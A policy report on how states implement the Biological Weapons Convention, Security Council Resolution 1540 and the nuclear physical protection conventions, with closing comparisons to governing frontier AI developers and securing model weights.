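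The Convention has no inspectorate. Its only permanent staff work in the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, which has four posts, one of them funded only until 2027. By comparison, the OPCW, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, employs several hundred people. A government that suspects a breach can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

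The lack of inspectors probably weakens domestic supervision as well. CBW Events argues that routine international visits give governments a reason to keep their data accurate, and that without them governments have less incentive to maintain rigorous controls. This is plausible, but the OPCW's low inspection rates suggest that visits can provide only part of that incentive.

### Two ways to carry out Article IV

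The United States has both a criminal ban on biological weapons and a licensing system for laboratories. Section 175 of title 18 of the US Code allows a life sentence for anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon. It applies abroad if an American commits the offence or is the victim. In 2001 Congress added a lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, for possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors can bring this charge without proving that the person planned an attack.

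The select agent rules cover lawful laboratories and apply to a list of several dozen dangerous organisms and toxins, including anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus. A laboratory must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture before it may hold anything on the list. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. The laboratory must keep an inventory, report any theft, loss or release, and admit government inspectors. Congress first regulated transfers between laboratories, in 1996, but a laboratory could still hold many of these organisms without telling the federal government. Congress extended the rules to possession in 2002, after the anthrax letters of 2001.

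Argentina relied mainly on its general criminal code, according to its account in the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Compliance by States Parties with their obligations under the Convention* (2011). Article 189 bis sets a sentence of 5 to 15 years for anyone who makes, supplies, acquires or holds "toxic or biologically dangerous materials" in order to endanger public security. Possession alone carries 3 to 6 years if the person has no legal authorisation or cannot justify it by domestic or industrial use. Another article sets 3 to 15 years for spreading an infectious disease dangerous to humans. Argentina also licensed exports of biological agents and equipment and regulated the transport of infectious substances.

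A state with only criminal provisions like Article 189 bis has prohibited biological weapons but done little to prevent private actors from getting them. It could imprison someone for making a weapon, and for longer than many countries would. But a private laboratory that kept anthrax cultures for vaccine research in an unlocked freezer might have broken no law, and no official would have to know that the laboratory exists. The state's possession offence would help only if another law specified who needs authorisation and an agency checked compliance. In the United States, possessing the cultures without registration is itself a crime, and inspectors would object to the unlocked freezer.

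The American system also has a gap, because a newly designed pathogen may not be on any list, and a laboratory could then hold it without registering. The criminal ban would still apply to anyone who made the pathogen as a weapon.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

Governments tried to add an inspection system in the 1990s. A special conference in 1994 set up the Ad Hoc Group, which drafted a binding protocol of about 200 pages. The protocol would have required states to declare certain facilities, including biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and some vaccine plants. A new international organisation would have visited a random selection of the declared facilities and investigated alleged breaches.

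In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote the argument that it would not improve verification, would do little to deter states that wanted biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The first objection is a serious technical one. An OPCW inspector can look for a Schedule 1 chemical that should not be in a factory, but many dangerous organisms occur in nature and in legitimate research, and a plant can quickly sterilise its equipment. Supporters of the protocol replied that declarations and visits would still make a secret programme harder to hide.

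The drug industry was also less willing to accept inspection than the chemical industry had been. Its main American trade association opposed routine visits because a company's microbial strains and production methods can be among its most valuable secrets.

The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks, although several delegations wanted to continue. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) points out that they could have continued without the consensus rule. The group's mandate has never formally ended.

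### What the Working Group has drafted

The 2022 review conference set up a new Working Group to strengthen the Convention, with national implementation as one of its seven topics. It too works by consensus. The chair's draft of October 2025 has five paragraphs on national implementation. They encourage states to update their laws on materials and research that have both peaceful and hostile uses, to develop voluntary codes of conduct and risk management standards for laboratories, to name national contact points and to submit their confidence-building forms on time. Under the draft, states should also encourage private laboratories to meet the highest standards of safety and security. The draft would also give the Implementation Support Unit resources to help governments that ask.

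The BWC Working Group's paragraphs would create no new legal duty for states or firms. They contain no request for laboratory licensing and no deadline for passing laws. Even so, delegations disagreed about them. Some did not want codes of conduct mentioned under this heading, according to CBW Events' *WG6 discussions on national implementation and mechanism details* (2025), and others worried that export controls would be too restrictive. The Philippines pointed out that a law without a budget achieves little.

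The draft's section on verification could matter more for companies. It would create another working group to study mandatory declarations, on-site checks and a possible new organisation. That group would report to the review conference due in 2032, so declarations by private laboratories are unlikely to become compulsory before then. In February 2026 the United States proposed limiting the study to Articles I and II, which would have left out Article IV. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that many delegations resisted.

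Most delegations support the package, including proposed bodies for scientific advice and international assistance. They accept parts they dislike because they see the package as the first real chance since 2001 to build institutions. Iran and Russia have been the main objectors. Iran has long opposed export restrictions that it regards as contrary to Article X. Guthrie, in comments he labels personal, criticises Iran for repeatedly proposing amendments that no other delegation had supported.

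Russia has long argued for a legally binding protocol, and it is fair to ask what voluntary measures can verify. Its objections to the role of observers have limited the parties' annual meetings to procedural matters since 2022. Russia also demands that states declare their military laboratories abroad. *لافروف* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Arabic, reports that Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told a seminar on national implementation in September 2026 that some states' military biological work abroad raised serious questions. On this view, the main danger lies in what other governments do, which a law on private laboratories would not address.

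By the end of the August 2026 session, negotiators had agreed on 93.5% of the text, formally or informally. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that this agreement is provisional and states may abandon it if the whole report fails. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without a deal.

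The tenth session, the last under the group's mandate, opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with no agreed report. In a video address, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for stronger controls and warned that AI could greatly increase the biological threat, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. UNODA scheduled the session to end on 11 December. Any report would still need a decision by the review conference in 2027. Some delegates have suggested working through the 1925 Geneva Protocol if the talks fail, but that treaty bans only use in war and does not require states to legislate against private actors.

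## Resolution 1540: the Security Council orders every state to legislate

The chemical and biological weapons conventions bind only the states that join them. On 28 April 2004 the 15 members of the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1540*, which bound all 191 countries then in the United Nations. It orders every state to outlaw private acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to control the materials used to make them.

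The United States and Britain sponsored Resolution 1540 because they believed existing international law did not deal with terrorists acquiring chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to the International Peace Institute (2012). The vote came less than three months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to running a nuclear sales network.

### How the Council could bind states that had not agreed

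Every state that joins the UN agrees, under Article 25 of its Charter, to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Chapter VII lets the Council take measures against a "threat to the peace" once it has found under Article 39 that one exists. Resolution 1540 makes that finding in its first sentence, which calls the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to international peace and security. The states outside the Council in 2004 had therefore agreed to this procedure when they joined the UN, but not to the resolution itself.

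Governments disagreed about whether the resolution needed to invoke Chapter VII. At the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting* (2004), an open debate six days before the vote, Brazil and Algeria argued that Article 25 already made any Council decision binding. Spain wanted the reference to Chapter VII so that nobody could doubt the text's legal force.

Chapter VII decisions also override a state's other treaty obligations (Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst 2004, *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction*). To protect the existing treaties, paragraph 5 of the resolution rules out any reading that would conflict with the chemical and biological conventions or the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

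Only part of the resolution is binding. Paragraphs 1 to 5 begin with "Decides" and create duties. The paragraphs on drawing up national control lists and on informing industry of its obligations use the weaker "calls upon", as the biological treaty's review conferences did.

### What paragraphs 1 to 3 require

Paragraph 1 forbids states from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, move or use these weapons or their means of delivery. It is the only one of the three paragraphs that does not require states to take action.

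Paragraph 2 requires each state to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using the weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and people who assist or finance the activity. The list includes use and transfer, which Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention omits. The ban applies "in particular for terrorist purposes", so it prioritises terrorism but also covers a smuggler who only wants money. The word "enforce" means that states must apply these laws as well as pass them. But paragraph 2 sets no penalties and does not specify whether states must prosecute their nationals for acts abroad.

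Paragraph 3 is about prevention. It requires "appropriate effective" measures of four kinds:

- accounting for sensitive items and securing them in production, use, storage and transport;
- physical protection;
- border controls and policing against trafficking and brokering;
- controls on exports, re-exports and goods passing through a country, with civil or criminal penalties for violations.

The export controls must also cover the financing and transport of a sale and include checks on the end user. A government that follows paragraph 3 must therefore regulate banks, brokers and shipping companies as well as manufacturers.

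The controls apply to the weapons, their means of delivery and "related materials". A footnote defines related materials as materials, equipment and technology that could be used to make or deliver the weapons and that are covered by "relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements" or a national control list. The resolution has no list of its own. Some of the most detailed lists come from informal groups of exporting countries, such as the Australia Group for chemical and biological equipment, which had little more than 30 members in 2004. Pakistan told the Council that countries outside such groups did not have to accept their lists. South Africa warned that without a clear list, states would control different things, and that the rules might affect hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics. One government can therefore require an export licence for equipment that another leaves uncontrolled,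 while both believe they comply.

### Who counts as a non-state actor

The resolution defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" when it carries out activities covered by the text. In the April debate, the American representative used the simpler phrase "those not authorized by the State". Datan (2005) points out in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that the resolution does not depend on a definition of "terrorist", which UN members have never agreed on. It depends instead on state authorisation, so it applies differently to a terrorist cell, an unlicensed exporter and a licensed firm.

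A terrorist cell making sarin in a rented house is a non-state actor, since no government has authorised it. Secret backing from an intelligence service would probably not change that, because the authority must be lawful and a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot lawfully authorise a sarin attack. The sponsoring state would also breach paragraph 1.

The exporter is less obviously a non-state actor. Suppose a registered company with a legitimate business ships a corrosion-resistant reactor vessel abroad without the licence its government requires. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that the definition is wide enough to include ordinary commercial enterprises, and give the example of a company that transports chemical weapons without government permission. On that reasoning, the exporter is a non-state actor for this shipment. But the ban in paragraph 2 covers weapons and means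 of delivery, and a reactor vessel is neither. The exporter would break that ban only if it was assisting someone's attempt to make a weapon. Otherwise the state has to rely on the export penalties that paragraph 3 requires, which may be only a fine.

A laboratory that holds ricin for medical research under a British licence acts under lawful authority, so it is not a non-state actor while it keeps to the licence. If it let an employee sell some of the ricin to an unlicensed buyer, it would be a non-state actor for that sale. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst read paragraph 3 as applying to everyone who handles the items, whether state, industry or terrorist group, so the laboratory's ordinary work is still subject to state supervision. The government must make sure that the ricin is accounted for and locked up.

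The definition leaves unclear whether a careful private laboratory is a non-state actor if its country does not license such work. The laboratory has broken no law, but it has no authorisation either. The American wording suggests that it is a non-state actor. For a regulator, it is more useful to know that a country with no controls over the laboratory has probably failed to comply with paragraph 3.

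### The Committee, its experts and the matrix

The resolution set up the 1540 Committee to monitor how states carry it out. The committee consists of all 15 Council members and works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. A Group of Experts has assisted it since 2005.

The resolution called on states to report within six months on the steps they had taken or planned, and 185 of the 193 current UN members have now sent at least one report. The experts use these reports and other official information to fill in a matrix for each state, a table that breaks the resolution into individual measures and records which laws and penalties exist for each type of weapon. The total in the Committee's 2016 review was 64,076 possible measures, or 332 for each state, according to a note in *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025).

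The matrix records measures but does not grade states or rank their risks. The experts may not approach a government unprompted or suggest how it might best carry out the resolution, according to *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a case study by the Stimson Center, an American research institute. A country with a busy container port and a country with a large vaccine industry therefore start from the same list, with little official guidance on which measures matter most. The study found that governments tend to choose priorities based on what they already care about and where they can easily get help.

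Much of the Committee's work is providing that help. A state that lacks lawyers, equipment or trained customs officers can ask for assistance, and the Committee tries to find it a donor. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025) reports that 46 states and 20 international organisations had offered assistance by November 2025, but only five new requests had arrived that year. The Committee and its experts also visited four states, by invitation, to work on national action plans.

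One such plan is under way in Costa Rica. UNODA's newsletter *1540er Issue #4* (2026) describes a two-day workshop there in April 2026 with more than 40 participants from nearly 20 ministries and other institutions. The delivery company DHL explained how it manages supply-chain compliance, including checking shipments, customers and suppliers against sanctions lists. Such a workshop can help a customs service and a health ministry see that they share a problem, but it does not enact legislation.

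Progress on common standards has been slow. In 2011 the Council asked the Committee to consider writing a technical reference guide. The Committee approved its first guide, on export controls, in 2025, and states are not required to follow it.

A state that fails to act faces no automatic penalty. Britain assured the other delegations in 2004 that any enforcement "would require a new Council decision", which a permanent member could veto. The Committee has responded to the eight states that have never reported by writing to them, most recently in September 2025, and offering help.

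The Council has extended the Committee's mandate to the end of November 2032 and asked for a comprehensive review by December 2027. The Committee was understaffed when preparations for the review began. According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), it had no chair in March 2026 because Council members were still negotiating who would lead their committees, and only six of its nine expert posts were filled. The United States, which held the Council's presidency that month, had to present the Committee's annual briefing in the chair's place.

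The members also disagree about the experts' role. The United States wants looser oversight of them, while Russia insists that they work under the Committee's strict direction. The experts' proposals go ahead only if no Committee member objects. In November 2025 the United States complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings.

### May the Council legislate?

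Before 2001 the Council's decisions, including those that set up war crimes tribunals, dealt with particular conflicts. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, dates the change to Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which placed general counter-terrorism duties on every state. Resolution 1540 was the second resolution of this kind. Scholars soon began to call the Council a legislator, although Talmon (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislature*, notes that international lawyers had long held that no world legislature existed. Hou (2022), in *Legitimatizing UN Security Council as Legislator*, complains that writers call resolutions "legislative" by instinct, without saying which features make them so.

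The sponsors' main argument was speed. Britain said in the April debate that only the Council could act quickly and with enough authority, and that a treaty might take years or never be agreed. Singapore accepted that a treaty would be ideal but said that "time is not on our side". The failure of the biological weapons protocol supports their point.

A resolution also applies to countries that refuse to sign treaties. New Zealand valued the draft because it would restrain states that had chosen not to join the main agreements. India, Pakistan and Israel, for example, had not joined the NPT, but all three now had to control nuclear materials and exports. They did not have to accept the NPT, and India warned that it would reject any interpretation that used the resolution to impose treaty obligations.

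Opponents objected mainly that the resolution would bind states without their consent. Indonesia argued that states can acquire legal obligations only voluntarily. At the UN Security Council's *4950th meeting (Resumption 1)* (2004), Egypt said that the Charter gives the Council no legislative authority. In *Statement by Mr. Danesh-Yazdi on the Draft Resolution on Nonproliferation*, Iran's representative described the role the Council was claiming as that of a "global legislature". Article 26 of the Charter gives their legal case some support, because it has the Council draw up plans for regulating armaments but submit them to the UN's members. Pakistan also argued that terrorists were unlikely to obtain nuclear weapons soon, and that there was therefore no threat to the peace in the Charter's sense.

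These arguments are hard to test, because no court routinely reviews the Council's decisions. Oosthuizen and Wilmshurst conclude that states must treat a resolution as valid unless a body such as the International Court of Justice takes up the question. Wang argues that the Council has not acquired a general power to legislate and that these resolutions misuse its powers, but still considers them binding. On either view, a government deciding whether to pass a law has to treat the resolution as binding.

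The permanent members' position is a more lasting grievance. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States all have nuclear weapons, and each can veto Council action against itself. Pakistan said such a body was a poor choice to oversee non-proliferation or disarmament. India asked, "But who will monitor the monitors?" The Philippines noted that most of the countries taking on the new duties had no such weapons to spread. If all states had negotiated a treaty instead, those countries might have demanded something in return, such as faster disarmament. Resolution 1540 mentions disarmament only in its preamble and in general calls to carry out existing treaties.

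The third complaint was that the draft was vague. Switzerland singled out the phrase "appropriate and effective laws" as too imprecise. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, warned that unclear definitions would cause long arguments when national parliaments tried to apply them.

The sponsors replied that the Council was setting goals and leaving the methods to states. France said each government would be free to choose its own penalties, regulations and practical measures. The final text largely matches this description. States adopt the laws "in accordance with their national procedures", and the resolution does not prescribe a licensing system, a prison term or a particular agency.

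The drafting history also weakens the claim that the permanent members simply imposed the text. They negotiated among themselves for months, but then revised the draft three times after consulting other governments. A reference to intercepting shipments was removed at China's request. At the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), where the Council voted, Pakistan listed changes that had allowed it to vote in favour. These changes made clear that the duties were not retroactive and that no state had to join a treaty, and they grouped the binding paragraphs together. Pakistan still maintained that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". The 176 UN members outside the Council had no vote, so consultation did not amount to their consent.

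Leaving the methods to states addresses the complaint about sovereignty but makes the complaint about vagueness worse. If each government decides what is appropriate, the Committee has little basis for telling any of them that its laws are inadequate. The Stimson Center reports that sharing model laws has helped states move towards a common understanding of the terms, but states are not obliged to follow these models.

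Several supporters saw the resolution as a stopgap. Switzerland wanted a provisional regime, and Pakistan hoped that treaties would soon relieve the Council of its exceptional role. The Council originally set up the Committee for two years. No treaty has replaced the resolution, and a British diplomat still described it to the Council in 2026 as the only universal, legally binding instrument of its kind (MacNaughtan, in *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*). An emergency resolution on another technology would probably also last.

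### Extending the resolution to AI, or copying it

Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, proposes widening Resolution 1540 to cover AI's effect on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction, with guidelines for implementing the new provisions. She argues that an autonomous system designed to deliver such a weapon would already count as a "means of delivery", but technologies with both civilian and military uses seem to fall outside the resolution.

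The second point overstates the gap. "Related materials" include technology that could be used to design or produce a weapon, as long as a relevant treaty, arrangement or national control list covers it. A government could therefore bring an AI model for designing pathogens within paragraph 3 by adding it to its control list, without any new resolution. The ban in paragraph 2 applies whatever tools are used, so it already covers someone who uses a chatbot to help make a nerve agent. But the resolution does not oblige states to list AI models, and it does not address AI risks unrelated to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, such as cyberattacks or a developer losing control of a system.

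Officials who work on the resolution have begun to discuss AI as an export control problem. According to UNODA, Japan and the Philippines held a forum for government and industry in Manila in March 2026, where participants discussed AI, semiconductors and biotechnology. They were concerned that such technologies can cross borders without a physical shipment. This suggests a modest route in which states update their control lists and the 1540 Committee offers advice but, again, cannot compel states to follow it.

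A separate resolution modelled on 1540 could go further and require every state to license frontier AI developers or secure their models against theft. The Stimson Center has already suggested using the 1540 matrix as a guide for putting international cybersecurity norms into practice. An AI resolution would be harder to draft than 1540. The Council could demand a complete ban on private nerve agent weapons because they have no lawful use, but most uses of a frontier model are lawful, so the resolution would have to rely almost entirely on controls like those in paragraph 3 of Resolution 1540. Those controls depend on lists made elsewhere, and no global treaty has a comparable list of dangerous AI models. The resolution would also need to define "non-state actor" carefully, because under the 1540 wording a developer with a government licence would fall outside the ban as long as it followed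 the licence's terms.

Politics is the larger obstacle. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. In 2004 all five permanent members wanted to keep these weapons from terrorists, and the resolution did not restrict their own arsenals. Binding rules for AI developers would fall mainly on companies based in the United States and China, both of which can veto a resolution. Mexico worried in 2004 that Resolution 1540 would set a precedent for other new issues on the world agenda. Wang writes that the Council has instead largely avoided legislative resolutions over the past decade, partly because of its experience with this one, and that changes in world politics have made expanding the practice impossible.

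A serious AI incident could change governments' positions as quickly as the attacks of 2001 did, but the Council has recently shown little sign of movement on AI. On 31 December 2025 Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security. France was the only permanent member among them, and the statement took no position on how to govern AI. A Stimson Center commentary attributes the statement's careful language to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance. The General Assembly, where every state has a vote, set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI in August 2025. It cannot order states to regulate companies, so binding duties that began there would still need a treaty and each country's consent.

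## Nuclear security conventions: protecting materials and prosecuting offenders

Resolution 1540 requires states to account for and protect dangerous materials, but leaves the methods to each government. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material provides some of the detail for civilian nuclear material. It opened for signature in 1980 and entered into force in 1987. The parties adopted an Amendment in July 2005, three months after the UN General Assembly adopted a separate treaty on nuclear terrorism. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps the records of the 1980 Convention and helps states carry it out.

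### From shipments to whole facilities

The 1980 Convention set standards of protection only for material in international transport. According to NTI, the negotiating states regarded security within their borders as a domestic matter. Under the original text, reproduced in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, a state may not authorise an export until it has assurances that the material will be protected at a set level for the whole journey. The level depends on the type and quantity of material. Category I, the most sensitive, starts at 2 kg of plutonium, or 5 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20% or more, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025). Escorts must watch a Category I shipment constantly and stay in close contact with forces that could respond to an attack.

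The Convention's criminal provisions were wider than its protection duties from the start and covered peaceful nuclear material in domestic use and storage. A state therefore had to punish theft from a private fuel plant, but the Convention did not oblige it to require the plant's operator to fence the site.

Shipments were a reasonable place to begin. More than half of the thefts reported to the IAEA's trafficking database happened during transport, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*. But the database also covers radioactive sources in ordinary devices, which thieves may take for their scrap value, whereas the Convention covers only plutonium and certain forms of uranium.

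The Amendment extended the duty of protection to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport. The new Article 2A requires each state to run a system that guards against theft, finds missing material, protects against sabotage and limits the radiation released if sabotage succeeds (consolidated text in Centre for International Law, *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, 2019). The rules on sabotage matter most for power companies, because their fuel is usually a poor material for a bomb but an attack on a reactor could contaminate the surrounding area.

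The Amendment needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties and took almost eleven years to enter into force, on 8 May 2016. The United States ratified it on 31 July 2015, after Congress passed the necessary criminal law that June, whereas it had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention before passing the legislation to implement it.

### What the state must require of operators

Article 2A lists twelve Fundamental Principles, lettered A to L. Three of them set out how a government should supervise a private operator:

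- Principle C calls for a licensing system or another form of authorisation, with inspections and effective sanctions.
- Principle D calls for a competent authority with enough legal power, money and staff. The state should also take steps to keep this regulator effectively independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy.
- Principle E gives licence holders, such as plant operators and shippers, the "prime responsibility" for carrying out physical protection.

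Suppose a company applies for a licence to run a fuel plant, and the regulator attaches conditions on fences, guards and staff checks. The company pays for and runs these measures, and government inspectors check that it does. If the ministry that wanted the plant built also issued the licence, it would have a reason to overlook weak security. Principle D addresses this risk.

Principle A states that responsibility for the system "rests entirely" with the state. This is consistent with Principle E because the two principles cover different relationships. Other governments can hold the state to its treaty duties, and the state holds the company to its licence. A government therefore cannot excuse a missing inspection system by pointing out that the plant is private.

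Under Principles G, H and I, the state should base its protection rules on a current assessment of the threat, require stronger protection for more attractive material, and require several layers of defence. A store of separated plutonium would therefore need much stronger protection than a store of natural uranium.

These duties differ in legal force. Each state "shall" have a legal framework and a competent authority, and outsiders can check whether it has them. It must apply the twelve principles only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", which is closer to an obligation of conduct. A state may also exempt material that it reasonably judges to pose little risk.

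### The offences states must create

The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism, usually called the Nuclear Terrorism Convention, has been in force since 2007. It covers all kinds of radioactive material, including the sources in hospital machines. The table compares its offences with those in the physical protection convention before and after the Amendment.

| Conduct | Physical protection convention, 1980 | After the 2005 Amendment | Nuclear Terrorism Convention, 2005 |
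|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, robbery, embezzlement or fraud | Offence | Offence | No separate offence |
| Unauthorised possession or use | If it causes, or is likely to cause, death, serious injury or substantial property damage | Adds substantial environmental damage | If the person intends death, serious injury or substantial damage; for use, also if the aim is coercion |
| Moving material across a border without authority | No separate offence | Offence | No separate offence |
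| Attack on a nuclear facility | No separate offence | If the person intends serious harm from radiation or knows it is likely | If it releases or risks releasing radioactive material, with intent to harm or coerce |
| Demanding material by threat or force | Offence | Offence | Offence, including demands for devices and facilities |
| Organising the crime or helping a group commit it | Participation only | Offence | Offence |

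The two treaties differ mainly in what prosecutors must prove about intent. A smuggler who carries uranium across a border for money commits an offence under the Amendment, even if he does not intend to hurt anyone. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention would cover him only if he meant to cause harm or knowingly helped a group that did. A thief who sells a hospital's caesium source for scrap probably falls outside both treaties, so the state must rely on its ordinary theft law.

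Neither treaty expressly requires states to make companies criminally liable. An operator that leaves a gate unlocked has not intentionally committed any of these crimes, so the regulator has to deal with it through the licence. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention adds little to the regulation of operators, obliging states only to make "every effort" to protect radioactive material, taking IAEA recommendations into account.

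### A theft in one country and an arrest in another

Suppose a technician steals plutonium from a private plant in state A, and police find her in state B. Both states have joined the amended Convention. Because the theft happened in A, A must have a law that allows its courts to try her. If she is a national of a third state that has also joined the Convention, that state must have such a law too.

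State A should tell other affected governments about the theft as soon as possible. If A asks for help, B must co-operate as far as feasible in recovering the plutonium, and must return what it finds. Once B is satisfied that the circumstances warrant it, B must detain the technician or take other steps to stop her leaving.

State B's first option is to extradite her to A. Any extradition treaty between the two countries automatically treats the theft as an extraditable offence. If B requires a treaty but has none with A, it may use the Convention as the legal basis. Under the Amendment, B may not refuse merely because she had a political motive, but it may refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe that A wants to punish her for her race, religion, nationality, ethnic origin or political opinions.

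Suppose someone steals nuclear material in state A and flees to state B. Under the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, if B does not extradite the suspect, perhaps because its constitution forbids extraditing its own nationals, it must send the case to its prosecutors "without exception whatsoever and without undue delay". Lawyers call this rule "extradite or prosecute". B can prosecute only if its courts have jurisdiction over a theft committed abroad by someone now in B, so the Convention requires B to pass a law giving them that jurisdiction. A must supply the evidence it has.

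The rule does not guarantee a trial, because the prosecutors in B apply their own law and may decide that the evidence is too weak. It also does not bind a country that has joined neither convention, so a suspect who reached such a country might avoid both extradition and prosecution.

### Keeping accounts of private material

Guards and criminal laws are of limited use if nobody notices that nuclear material is missing. The rules on accounting for this material come from separate treaties, the safeguards agreements between states and the IAEA. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires its members without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement covering all their nuclear material. These agreements are mainly meant to detect a government diverting material to weapons, but the accounts can also reveal theft by an employee.

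The standard agreement obliges the state to maintain a national system to account for and control nuclear material, whoever owns it. The state therefore needs a law that makes private operators measure their stocks, keep records, file reports and admit inspectors. The government reports each inventory change to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. IAEA inspectors compare these reports with the plant's records and take measurements. In the European Union, operators report directly to the European Commission under regulations that bind them without a national statute.

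The central calculation resembles a shop's stock-take:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments and other removals − closing stock

A plant that starts with 20,000 kg of uranium, receives 5,000 kg and ships 4,800 kg should have 20,200 kg left. If the count is 20,195 kg, then 5 kg is unaccounted for. This does not prove theft, since scales are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes. Inspectors have to judge whether measurement error can explain the gap.

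These accounts do not cover companies that handle no nuclear material, such as a firm that makes parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA introduced in 1997 after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, covers some of them. A state that accepts it must describe the scale of operations at each site that makes listed items, such as centrifuge rotor tubes, and update the description every year. Every three months it must also report exports of listed equipment, including the quantity and where the buyer intends to use it. The importing state must confirm the delivery if the IAEA asks. Inspectors can request access to a manufacturing site to resolve a question about these reports, and the state can arrange the visit so that commercial secrets stay protected.

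The Protocol imposes a weaker duty for private research. States must report nuclear fuel research that they fund or authorise, even if it uses no nuclear material. They need only make "every reasonable effort" to report private research on enrichment or reprocessing. The drafters evidently accepted that a government may not know what every private laboratory is doing.

At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 countries without nuclear weapons had both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the safeguards agreement, so their governments had no duty under the Protocol to report on equipment manufacturers. Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan had neither.

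### Membership and the 2022 conference

By October 2025 the Physical Protection Convention had 165 parties and the Amendment 138, according to an article carried by Energy Jobline (2025). The Amendment applies only to states that ratify it, so the other 27 parties are bound only by the 1980 version. South Africa accepted the Amendment in 2024 and Mongolia in 2025. Iran and North Korea, both of which have enriched uranium, have joined neither the Convention nor the Amendment. The Nuclear Terrorism Convention has a smaller membership, with more than 120 parties.

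The parties to the Amendment held their first review conference in Vienna from 28 March to 1 April 2022, having planned it for 2021. They concluded that the amended text was still adequate and shared their experience of carrying it out, but added no binding standards. Russian forces had by then seized nuclear sites in Ukraine, and the American ambassador Bonnie Jenkins condemned Russia's conduct there as "brazen and irresponsible". But the Convention does not govern what armed forces do in a war where humanitarian law applies.

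The next conference is due in April 2027. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 3* (March 2026) backed that plan but warned of a significant funding shortfall in parts of the IAEA's nuclear security work.

### How much is left to the state

The Amendment brought domestic facilities under the Convention but did not set a level of protection for them. The specific levels in the Convention's annex still apply only to international transport, and the Convention does not make the IAEA's detailed recommendations for domestic sites binding. Two countries could therefore guard the same quantity of plutonium very differently and both claim to comply.

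The Convention provides for no inspections. States must inform the IAEA of their implementing laws, but they may withhold information whose disclosure would endanger their security. Oman joined in June 2022 and had not sent its legislation by February 2025, according to NTI. The IAEA reviews a country's physical protection only if its government asks, and completed five such reviews in the year to June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025). It also helped 13 countries draft nuclear security laws and regulations. Outsiders comparing countries have to rely on unofficial measures such as NTI's Nuclear Security Index. A government that believes another is in breach may have no court to go to, because at least 17 parties, including China, France, Pakistan and Russia, have opted out of binding dispute settlement.

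A larger gap is that the amended Convention excludes nuclear material kept for military purposes and any facility that contains it. Most of the world's weapons-usable material is in military programmes. The preamble only records an understanding that such material receives "stringent physical protection". The Nuclear Terrorism Convention does not exclude military material, so its criminal provisions also cover a terrorist who obtains plutonium from a weapons plant.

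### Parallels with AI model weights

The closest parallel for AI developers is licensing and inspection. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied American nuclear regulation and other security regimes for ways to protect developers' systems, including model weights, the files that contain a trained model. One of their options would require developers of high-risk models to submit a security plan and undergo inspections, with suspension for violations. They could not tell which existing regimes produce the best security, because little data is public. Nuclear material accounting is a closer parallel for computer chips than for weights, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens a chip registry to it. Weights can be copied without the physical limits on fissile material, although the same paper notes that their size may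 make copying easier to detect. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found no obvious nuclear equivalent to the release of weights. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) instead compares protecting weights with protecting weapon designs, and warns that publication is irreversible. A duty to recover and return stolen material would do little to secure stolen weights, because the thief could keep a copy.

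## Official counts: how many states have passed laws and sent reports

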